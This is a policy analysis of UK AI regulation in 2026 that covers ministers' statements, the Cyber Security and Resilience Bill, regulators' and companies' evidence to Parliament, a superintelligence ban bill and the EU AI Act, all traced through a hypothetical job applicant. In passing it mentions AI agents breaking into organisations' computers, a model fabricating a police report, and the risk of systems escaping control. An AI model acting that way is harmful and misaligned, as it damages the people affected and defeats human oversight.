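Starmer's government ended in July 2026. Burnham became Prime Minister and disbanded the science and technology department, which led to an urgent question in the House of Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The change of government could have revived the promised law, but at the Labour Party conference that autumn Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

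Narayan said the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, responded that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training, and a company with enough money could buy the licences.

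The lack of data centres is an even weaker substitute for a law, because the government is trying to attract investment in them. Copyright also does little to stop a company from training a model abroad and selling it in the UK. In its case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Narayan's argument might explain why a superintelligence is unlikely to come from a British data centre soon, but it doesn't show that British people are safe from one built elsewhere. Stan reports that the government has also rejected Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

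By 12 October, Narayan's tone had changed. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills but the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He took this to show that expert institutions matter as well as laws.

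The comparison is good, and it supports his emphasis on AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists. But an Act of Parliament created the inspectorate and gave its inspectors a right to enter the mills, and AISI has no such right. In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. AISI kept its access and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a regulator with legal powers would not have had to negotiate for access, at least with a company that wanted to sell in the UK.

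The written statement also said that government experts had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments, and that officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan said ministers were considering changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with cyber attacks and loss of control.

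The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help ministers understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. Developers could come within the Bill as critical suppliers to essential services, for example if an energy company or data centre used their models.

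If Smith is right, the clause would give the state its first real legal power to examine frontier models, which would partly meet the committee's demand for a regulator able to test AI. But the power would address cyber security threats, such as those to the electricity supply, and not discrimination by a company whose CV program marks women down. The clause would give the rejected applicant no notice, explanation or remedy. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little time to examine it. The complaint is fair, because the clause leaves so much to later regulations.

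The rest of the Bill updates the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. These organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill was not yet law in early December. MPs had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

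### International agreement before national law

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails, but enforcing them in the UK would still require changes to the law.

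| Proposed guardrail | UK law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No general duty on developers |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty on developers; the Cyber Bill would require some reporting of security incidents |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | AISI tests models with the developer's agreement; the Cyber Bill clause may add some compulsory powers |
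| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Criminal offences cover some harmful uses, such as making sexual images of children |

The case for international agreement is strong for frontier AI, because a system that escapes control abroad can still do damage in Britain. Narayan also pointed out in his October speech that developers release increasingly capable models openly. Once people can download a model, a regulator in one country has little control over who uses it. A British law might also persuade a company to launch elsewhere first, which would leave people in the UK exposed to a dangerous system without the benefits of using it.

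But some frontier development takes place in Britain. Narayan himself told the committee that many of the teams working on Google's Gemini models were based in King's Cross in London. The UK could place duties on that work without waiting for another country, though Google could respond by moving the work abroad. The UK could also require any company selling a model there to let AISI test it, just as it sets safety rules for imported cars.

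Timing is a bigger problem. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, about a year after his warning. AISI is supposed to publish details of new international standards sooner, before the G20 meeting in Miami. But G20 agreements are political promises that don't bind companies, and members can't be taken to court for breaking them.

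AISI's warning makes a slow process look risky. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, its leaders told him that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. They also said that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). If so, a government that waits for both the evidence and an international agreement may start writing its law too late. The letter does not prove that a British statute would help, but it is a good reason to prepare one while the talks go on.

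The UK has also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention but has not ratified it. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked in February what was stopping the government from doing so, Narayan said he saw "no significant obstacles", only a large programme of work. He called it an open question whether the treaty would lead the UK to place wider duties on private companies. Unlike a G20 compact, the Convention would legally bind the UK, and ratifying it would make the government's case for putting international agreement first more convincing.

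Burnham's priorities are also quite different from those Narayan described in February. Narayan had just returned from an AI summit in India, and he welcomed that governments were talking less about abstract long-term risks and more about harms people were already experiencing. By the end of November, the Prime Minister's main concern was losing control of AI. This was understandable after a year in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and Burnham suspected that AI tools had also enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

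But none of the four guardrails mentions discrimination or a person's right to challenge an automated decision. These problems mostly don't need a global solution. A supermarket in Leeds that uses a biased program to screen CVs is already subject to British law, and Parliament could strengthen that law without the G20's agreement. The international argument therefore supports going beyond national law on frontier AI, but it gives ministers little reason to delay the committee's proposals on notice, human review and redress.

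### The overdue reply

Ministers had not replied to the committee's report by 17 November, three days after the deadline, and their failure to reply prompted a joint letter of protest. Governments often answer select committees late, so the delay alone doesn't mean ministers have rejected the report. In a statement on 30 November, Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not promise an AI Bill or respond to the committee's recommendations.

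## What regulators, companies, campaigners and other MPs want instead

Several other groups, like the government, want something different from the committee's plan. The regulators that already deal with AI asked for money before new powers, and the companies that build it want existing agencies to stay in charge. Campaigners want the committee's Bill to be stricter. Another group of MPs is more worried about a handful of very powerful models than about software that screens CVs.

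### Regulators: money and staff before new powers

On 4 February 2026, Sir Desmond Swayne asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC whether more money, expertise, powers or guidance would help them regulate AI. All three complained about the pace of change, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript shows they were in quite different positions.

Andrew Breeze said Ofcom was "resourced to meet" the challenge of keeping up. It had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ofcom estimates that its online safety rules cover about 150,000 services, which is about 2,500 for each AI specialist. It would have to concentrate on the riskiest services even with twice the staff.

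Mary-Ann Stephenson's account of the EHRC was much bleaker. The commission has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and she expected only a small rise in the coming year. She called this a 35% cut, presumably after inflation. To restore the lost spending power, the budget would have to be:

£17.1 million ÷ 0.65 ≈ £26.3 million

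The extra £9.2 million is less than 2% of the £500 million that the latest Budget put into testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, although the £500 million may cover several years.

Stephenson said ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the last spending review, but never did so with the EHRC. With more money, the EHRC would examine AI in social security and criminal justice, and help other regulators understand equality law. William Malcolm gave no figures for the ICO, but said it could always do more with more money. He said it had the powers it needed when an organisation failed on transparency or accountability.

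The regulators' argument for putting money first works better for organisations that deploy AI than for those that develop it. Breeze said Ofcom's work with AISI was very helpful because Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", meaning the models. But AISI has no statutory powers either, so if a developer refused to cooperate, hiring more people at Ofcom would not help. Stephenson also conceded that poorly regulated areas such as social security might need additional regulation.

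### Companies: responsibility should follow control

Google's head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 21 January 2026. Five weeks later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, and Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme. All three praised the UK's approach, which is unsurprising given how few duties it places on developers. On the details, their answers differed:

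| Issue | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based rules | Rules should depend on the sector and the use | Start with the most harmful uses and keep the burden proportionate | Proposed no legal risk levels, but assesses its own models before release |
| Responsibility | Should differ between developers, deployers and users, depending on the harm | Should follow "meaningful control" | For Parliament to decide, with courts comparing the parties' liability |
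| Existing law | Check that a gap is real, and avoid duplicate laws | Human rights and data protection law are a strong foundation | Agencies that know each field should enforce the rules |

Microsoft's principle is very close to the committee's view that whoever is best able to prevent a harm should be responsible for preventing it. Microsoft and the committee disagree mainly about when to assign that responsibility. The committee wants to give each company its duties in advance, whereas Badanes said it was difficult to assign responsibility without a specific example. Waiting for an example lets a court consider all the facts, but somebody must first be harmed, find out and sue.

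The week before Google's hearing, the chief constable of West Midlands Police stepped down after the force relied on false information from another company's AI system, which had described trouble at a football match that never took place. The developer had some control over how often its model invented things, and the police could have checked what it produced. Both were partly responsible under Microsoft's principle, but the principle doesn't settle how a court should divide the damages between them.

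Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws asked Walden why the companies that make the profits should not be responsible, since they would then have a reason to raise their standards. Walden replied that responsibility depended on the harm and each party's relation to it. Kennedy was right about incentives, but profit is a less precise guide than control to who should be responsible, because the vendor and the supermarket also profit from a CV program.

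The sector rules Google prefers would not help the rejected job applicant much. Kennedy gave the example of an accountant who used AI and overstated a client's tax bill, and Walden said the bodies that oversee tax advisers should write guidance for them. Recruitment has no equivalent body. Guidance for tax advisers would also bind the accountant but not the model's developer, and the committee's main complaint about existing law is that it does the same.

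Still, the companies made some important concessions. Badanes said people should know when AI "materially shapes an outcome that affects their rights", and mentioned decisions about jobs. This is almost exactly the notice the applicant needs. Walden recommended using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a baseline. Under those principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should already look for human rights harms and prevent them, but the principles aren't legally binding. The committee's due diligence duty would make something similar compulsory, so Google may find it hard to object to it in principle.

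Lord Alton also asked Walden and Sherman whether any country was regulating AI in a way that protected human rights. Walden found it hard to point to any specific regulation, and Sherman did not think there was a single model to follow. Their answers give Sobel's worldwide verdict a little support, but both had just complimented the UK, and a technology company has little reason to recommend another country's strict law.

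Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that Meta and Microsoft wanted countries to agree on more consistent rules. Sherman said Meta does not build separate models for the UK, France and the US. If Britain imposed a duty on developers, the company would therefore have to change its models everywhere, add safeguards for Britain or withhold them there. Consistent rules could solve that problem whether strict or lenient. But the example Badanes gave, the G7's Hiroshima process, produced a voluntary code, which would fall well short of what the committee wants.

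### Campaigners: a Bill with no harmful exemptions

Ten campaigners and researchers protested about the government's overdue reply in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the digital rights group dated 1 December on its website. They largely endorse the committee's plan and make five demands:

| Demand | Does it go beyond the committee? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory duties on those involved at every stage of the AI lifecycle | No |
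| A ban on AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights | Possibly; the committee would consult the public on the list |
| An independent regulator with enough capacity, power and resources | On funding, yes; the committee's press notice asks for strong powers but doesn't mention money |
| Ratification of the Framework Convention | No |
| No exceptions or exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights | Yes |

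The last demand is the most ambitious. The 2025 data legislation lets the police withhold the safeguards on automated decisions to protect an investigation, and the Framework Convention does not cover national defence. The campaigners want the UK to ratify the convention but would presumably oppose the same exemption in a British Bill. These positions are consistent, because a country can protect people better than a treaty requires, but ratification alone would not satisfy the campaigners.

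Exemptions for the police and border officials would remove protection where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom and where people can't choose a different provider. But a suspect who learns too early that detectives have run a face search might destroy evidence. The police could address both problems by telling people about the search once the investigation was over. The campaigners object only to exemptions that reduce the ability to protect rights meaningfully, so whether they would accept delayed notice depends on whether they think it does that.

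Ratifying the Convention would probably change less than its place among the five demands suggests. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ratification would not materially change the ICO's powers, and Stephenson understood the Convention as bringing together existing human rights standards. Funding a regulator properly would do much more, and the campaigners and the EHRC agree on this.

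Some of the campaigners' earlier evidence was fairly close to the government's position. Privacy International recommended treating AI like any other technology and expecting it to comply with human rights law, a view consistent with Narayan's. But it also wanted the government to treat AI as infrastructure that creates new dependencies, and it complained that ministers had missed chances to regulate for nearly a decade. Silkie Carlo was blunter, saying the 2025 Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", according to Computer Weekly.

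Glitch, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and JUSTICE all sent witnesses to the inquiry before signing the letter. Their support shows that the committee took their concerns seriously, but it doesn't independently confirm that the committee was right.

### MPs worried about frontier AI

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its own AI inquiry with a hearing on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November.

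They support AI for economic reasons and cite estimates that it could add up to £38 billion a year to the UK's output. The estimates range from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and the low end would be worth about £12 billion.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how far filling each one would help the rejected job applicant, and is not the MPs' own:

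| Gap | Would filling it help her? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Only if the definition covers discrimination |
| No legal power to access models | Only if testers look for bias |
| No independent check on safety claims | Only if the claims cover bias |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | No |
| No safety evidence required before release | Only if it covers bias |
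| No compulsory incident reporting | Unlikely, because nobody may notice a biased shortlist |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Only if it reaches the CV program |
| Weak safeguards for releases that can't be reversed | No |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Probably |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Perhaps, if someone at the vendor knows about the bias |

If Parliament passed a law that covered only the five most powerful models, and the vendor had built its CV program on an older model that anyone can download, no company involved in rejecting the applicant would have any new duties. The software might not need a foundation model at all, since Durham's HART tool and the A-level grading formula affected people's lives without one.

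If the vendor had used one of the five models, the law might still not help her. The developer could show that the model would not break out of a test, attack a power station or help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but the model could still give women lower scores. The supermarket would not have to tell her about the program, show her how many women it had rejected or ask a person to reconsider her application.

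The MPs' proposals go beyond frontier models, however. They recommend five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework with protections and remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty on developers and the digital rights framework would address much of the human rights committee's case. The danger for the applicant is that ministers adopt the measures on frontier AI and leave digital rights for later.

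There are already signs of this. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, took credit for many of the principles in the Prime Minister's announcement of 30 November. According to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's report had set them out two weeks earlier. The overlap is real, since both wanted developers to report incidents and independent experts to check their safety work. But Burnham's four guardrails did not include the digital rights framework. (The claim of influence is harder to verify, as Burnham had also received AISI's warning the day before.)

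Someone would have to exercise the new powers to demand a model or stop its release. AISI has the expertise, but the MPs emphasise that it is not a regulator and want to protect the voluntary cooperation it has relied on. A good reason to give the powers to a separate body is that a developer might share less with scientists who could also ban its product. But that body would need AISI's findings, so developers might still share less with AISI.

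Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence has a much narrower purpose. On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it and to pursue an international agreement, Stan reports. They made up about one in 20 members of the two Houses, came from several parties, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

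The campaign group ControlAI, which published their letter, has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. According to its long title, the bill would prohibit the same activities as Sobel's bill and create powers to monitor and control AI. These powers matter because the authorities can't enforce a ban if they can't tell when someone is breaking it.

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, and ministers have refused to support this one. According to Breese, no country had a law specifically on superintelligence in October 2026, so the bill would have been the first. It would not have helped the job applicant, because she was not rejected by a superintelligence.

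Breese describes lawmakers as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm. A government can pursue both, although they compete for parliamentary time and a limited number of experts. Sobel supports the committee's broad AI Bill as well as the ban.

### One AI regulator or many?

These groups disagree most sharply about the committee's proposal for a single AI regulator. In the summary of its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. It wants a new body to do this and to have enforcement powers, which would reach systems that other regulators already cover. The existing regulators might welcome a new body that only co-ordinated regulation.

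Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a co-ordinating body over a "super-regulator", but they were a bit more cautious in the transcript. Breeze and Stephenson both called the question a live debate, and Breeze said any co-ordinating body should delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise.

A single regulator would give people one place to complain, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants, and it could notice patterns that separate regulators would miss. If a foundation model were biased, the EHRC might hear about a rejected job applicant and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) about a refused loan, and neither would know that both decisions involved the same model.

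It would also be expensive for every regulator to build its own technical team. Suppose the EHRC wanted as many AI specialists as Ofcom and each cost £100,000 a year, including overheads:

60 × £100,000 = £6 million

That would take 35% of the EHRC's budget. A team shared by all the regulators would be far cheaper, and it wouldn't need to be a regulator itself.

One argument for keeping many regulators is that AI is used so widely. Sherman expects AI to become as embedded in technology as the internet, and a body that regulated every product containing it would regulate most of the economy. Breeze asked whether AI was more like medicines, which have a dedicated regulator, or more like electricity, where nobody expects one regulator to judge both toasters and hospital ventilators.

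The electricity comparison, however, is a better argument for leaving particular uses of AI to existing regulators than for leaving foundation models without a regulator. The wiring in a building has to meet common safety standards whatever people plug into it, and UK law has nothing similar for foundation models.

A new regulator would also create new boundaries between regulators. Breeze said it is difficult to decide whether something is a companion chatbot or a therapy chatbot, which could currently determine whether online safety or medical rules apply. An AI regulator might help settle the question, or it might become a third body with its own view of which rules apply.

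Regulators have already tried co-ordinating without a new law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which began in 2020, brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority. They share expertise, advise companies whose products fall under several sets of rules and have gathered evidence on AI agents. Ofcom and the ICO have also worked together to investigate Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. But the forum can't order a company to do anything, and the EHRC is not a member, even though equality law would probably be the job applicant's best hope.

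Breeze thought four members was about right because a larger group would be harder to co-ordinate. Four regulators form six pairs that may need to work together. If all 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI joined, there would be:

13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 pairs

Most of those pairs would rarely have anything to discuss, but a forum with no staff to run it properly would understandably struggle.

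As a compromise, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes proposes a statutory AI Authority that would co-ordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor risks to the whole system (*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, 2026). He cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. That is strong support for independence, but Ofcom and the ICO are already independent, so the finding doesn't show whether people want one regulator or 13.

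An even lighter option is a short law that requires existing regulators to adopt common principles. A speaker in the House of Lords supported this on 4 June 2026 and warned against repeating the long delays of the Online Safety Act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law would be quick to pass, but it would not fill the gap in recruitment, which has no regulator to adopt the principles.

Ofcom was formed at the end of 2003 by merging five broadcasting and telecommunications regulators, and Parliament later added post and online safety to its remit. When the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, ministers could give the work to Ofcom, which already had lawyers, investigators and technologists. Age checks on pornography sites began in July 2025, and Breeze said many people had doubted the sites would introduce them.

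This is encouraging for supporters of a broad regulator, but the new legal powers probably mattered at least as much as the merger. Ofcom also took 21 months to get from the Act to the age checks. An AI regulator built from scratch would probably need longer, and the models could change several times before it started work.

Financial regulation in the UK is a warning against giving one regulator two very different jobs. The Financial Services Authority used to supervise both the soundness of banks and how they treated their customers. After the 2008 crisis, critics concluded that it had paid too little attention to whether banks might collapse, and Parliament replaced it with two regulators in 2013. Combining the jobs was not the only cause of the crisis, since the US had many financial regulators and a crisis as well. But an AI regulator responsible for both superintelligence and biased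 recruitment software would have a similar problem, and would probably pay more attention to the recruitment software.

On this evidence, a central body looks most useful for testing foundation models, which needs scarce technical staff and legal powers that no regulator has. It looks least useful for judging how a particular employer or hospital uses them, because that depends more on knowing the field, and several existing regulators could do it if they had more money.

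Researchers could gather better evidence by taking 1,000 AI complaints from across the 13 regulators and recording why each one succeeded or failed. If the regulators sent many people to one another, a single point of contact would help. If complaints sat in a queue, the regulators would need more staff. If an official understood the problem but could do nothing about it, someone would need new powers.

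Complaints would not reveal harm to people who never learn that AI was involved, so the researchers would also have to test some systems directly. If a CV program passes 30% of men and 20% of similarly qualified women, about 300 test CVs for each sex would usually be enough to detect the difference. A regulator with access to the program could run that test in an afternoon. If existing regulators had the money and legal right to run such tests and still missed the bias, the case for a new regulator would be much stronger.

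## Does the EU AI Act meet the committee's standard?

The EU's AI Act is the strongest counterexample to Sobel's verdict. The EU adopted it in June 2024 as a single binding law for 27 countries, and it applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some of its bans have been in force since February 2025, and violations can bring very large fines. But the duties that would most help the rejected job applicant will not start until December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

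### What the committee and its witnesses said about the Act

Rijo reports that the committee said the Act "may provide a useful point of departure" only on the scope of due diligence duties, and that it wanted provisions tailored to the UK. Neither the report's summary nor the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice mentions the Act, so neither contains an explicit finding that it fails the committee's standard. Sobel's sentence implies that it does, but he gives no reasons in his comment.

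According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript, Lord Alton asked three witnesses on 29 October 2025, with Sobel present, whether AI was effectively regulated anywhere in the world. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to the EU, listing its risk categories, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency duties, specific regulator and special rules for the most powerful models. The committee later recommended measures similar to most of these. However, Birtwistle was describing the law's contents rather than its results, since the high-risk requirements had not yet taken effect.

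The other two witnesses doubted that Britain could copy another country's approach. Sarah Kiden found it hard to say what had worked elsewhere and thought the UK's approach would have to be unique. Kevin Fong, a doctor who presents a radio programme about AI, said he had come across many breaches of people's rights in other jurisdictions. His example was a Norwegian man whom a language model falsely described as having murdered two of his children. Norway is outside the EU but applies EU data protection law, so the case suggests that strict rules may not bring quick redress. It is weak evidence about the AI Act because most of the Act did not yet apply.

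The written evidence was also mixed. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* used the Act as a benchmark for UK reform. ECNL did not name the Act in its summary, but wanted a law covering all AI systems "without blanket sectoral exemptions", which would be stricter than the Act.

### How the Act works

The Act mostly regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for a longer list of high-risk uses, requires people to be told that some systems are AI, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. It has separate rules for foundation models.

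The Act originally banned harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting solely from someone's profile or personality that they will commit a crime. It also banned indiscriminately collecting face images to build a recognition database, inferring sensitive traits such as religion from biometric data, and recognising emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, stopping a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

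A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit, benefits, policing and migration. The company that puts such a system on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", must:

- identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination
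- keep technical documentation and design the system to record its own activity
- design it so that a person can oversee it, and write instructions for the deployer
- assess whether it meets the requirements, then monitor it after it goes on sale

The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone competent, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious problems. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

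Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. A council that uses AI to screen job applications would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket using it for the same purpose would not.

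Developers of foundation models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, keep them secure, report serious incidents and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

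The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for foundation models, and national authorities enforce it for most other systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own models, including when the model and the system were developed by different companies in the same corporate group. For example, the AI Office would police a CV program sold by the model's developer, while a national authority would police one that an unrelated vendor built on the same model.

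### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

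| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new foundation models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on foundation models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for foundation models that were on the market before August 2025 |
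| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for recruitment, education, credit, policing and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The rules on AI in recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the National Law Review notes, so they have been delayed by 16 months. The delay for regulated products is one year, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on foundation models.

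The postponement matters because Sobel's verdict was about countries' "current" approach. When he gave it, the AI Act did not require employers in the EU to tell applicants that software had scored their CVs.

### The seven tests

The table separates what the Act will require once all of it applies from what already applied in early December 2026.

| Test | The Act on paper | Already in force |
|---|---|---|
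| 1. Duties on developers as well as deployers | Pass | For foundation models only |
| 2. Obligations graded by risk | Pass | Partly, since the high-risk duties are missing |
| 3. Bans | Pass on harmful uses, fail on superintelligence | The same |
| 4. Approval before high-risk use | Fail for most systems | Fail |
| 5. Notice and explanation | Pass | Mostly for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 6. A usable remedy with real human review | Partial | Mainly through older EU laws |
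| 7. An independent regulator | Pass for most systems, doubtful for foundation models | Strong powers over foundation models |

The Act best meets the committee's standard where the committee thinks UK law is weakest, because it gives most of the duties to the company that designs a high-risk system. A vendor can't use a contract to pass these duties on to a customer such as a supermarket.

Grading by use avoids having to decide how risky a foundation model is when it can both plan parties and rank job applicants, but the list of high-risk uses can leave out a risky use. A provider may also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The EU limited this exception by excluding any system that profiles people, so a CV program that scores applicants could not use it.

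The Act's bans cover a lot of what worried the committee. They clearly apply to Clearview AI's method of collecting face images and to software that judges employees' enthusiasm from their faces or voices. But the Act doesn't ban superintelligence or AGI. The developer of a very powerful model must reduce the risk of losing control of it, and the Commission can order companies to restrict or withdraw individual models, but the committee wants a prohibition.

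The Act most clearly fails the committee's standard on prior approval. For nearly all the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own system, signs a declaration that it complies and registers it in an EU database. No authority has to approve the system. An outside body must check some biometric systems and many medical devices, so the EU meets the standard for some products that can injure people.

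The EU Act's rules on notice and explanation are better than the UK's in an important way, because they apply even when a high-risk system only helps a human decide. People must be told about the system, and they have a right to an explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who read an applicant's CV after seeing her score from a hiring program would still have to tell her about the program. Under the UK's 2025 Act, the special safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved in a decision.

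The Act is much weaker on remedies. Anyone can complain to a national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its general supervision. It doesn't have to settle the case, and the Act gives no right to compensation or to human review of a decision. The Act gets a partial pass rather than a fail only because other EU laws provide some of the missing remedies.

The national authorities must be independent and can examine a system's documentation, test the system and order it off the market. The Commission has similar powers over foundation models. It is independent of the 27 governments, but it is the EU's executive, with its own policies on growth and trade. Whether it is "outside ministers' control" depends on how strictly one reads the committee's test.

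Judged strictly, the Act would therefore fail the committee's standard even as written, because it doesn't require prior approval for most high-risk systems or ban superintelligence. Those two requirements are among the more debatable. The gaps in redress are more damaging because they affect people whom the software has already treated unfairly.

### The job applicant under EU law

If the supermarket and the applicant were in Dublin, the Act could apply to the program's vendor and the foundation model's developer wherever they were based, because it covers companies that sell into the EU.

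| Company | Main duties under the Act | From |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Give the vendor information about the model, and reduce systemic risks if the model is powerful enough | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| Vendor | Check the training data for bias, reduce risks to rights, document the program, and assess and register it | 2 December 2027 |
| Supermarket | Follow the instructions, assign a competent overseer, keep logs, and tell the applicant about the program and explain its role | 2 December 2027 |

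If she was rejected in December 2026, the vendor and the supermarket owed her almost nothing under the Act. A chain that turns down 30,000 people a year would make this many rejections during the postponement:

30,000 × 16 ÷ 12 = 40,000

The wait could be even longer for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, because the Act applies to them only once their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line, but private employers have no such deadline. This creates a perverse incentive, since a vendor that updated its program often would probably lose this protection quickly, while one that left it alone could keep selling an old and possibly biased program.

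Once the duties apply, the applicant should learn about the program, and she could then ask the supermarket what role the score played. A reply such as "Your application scored 41 out of 100, and we only read those above 60" might satisfy the Act, but it wouldn't tell her whether women score lower than men.

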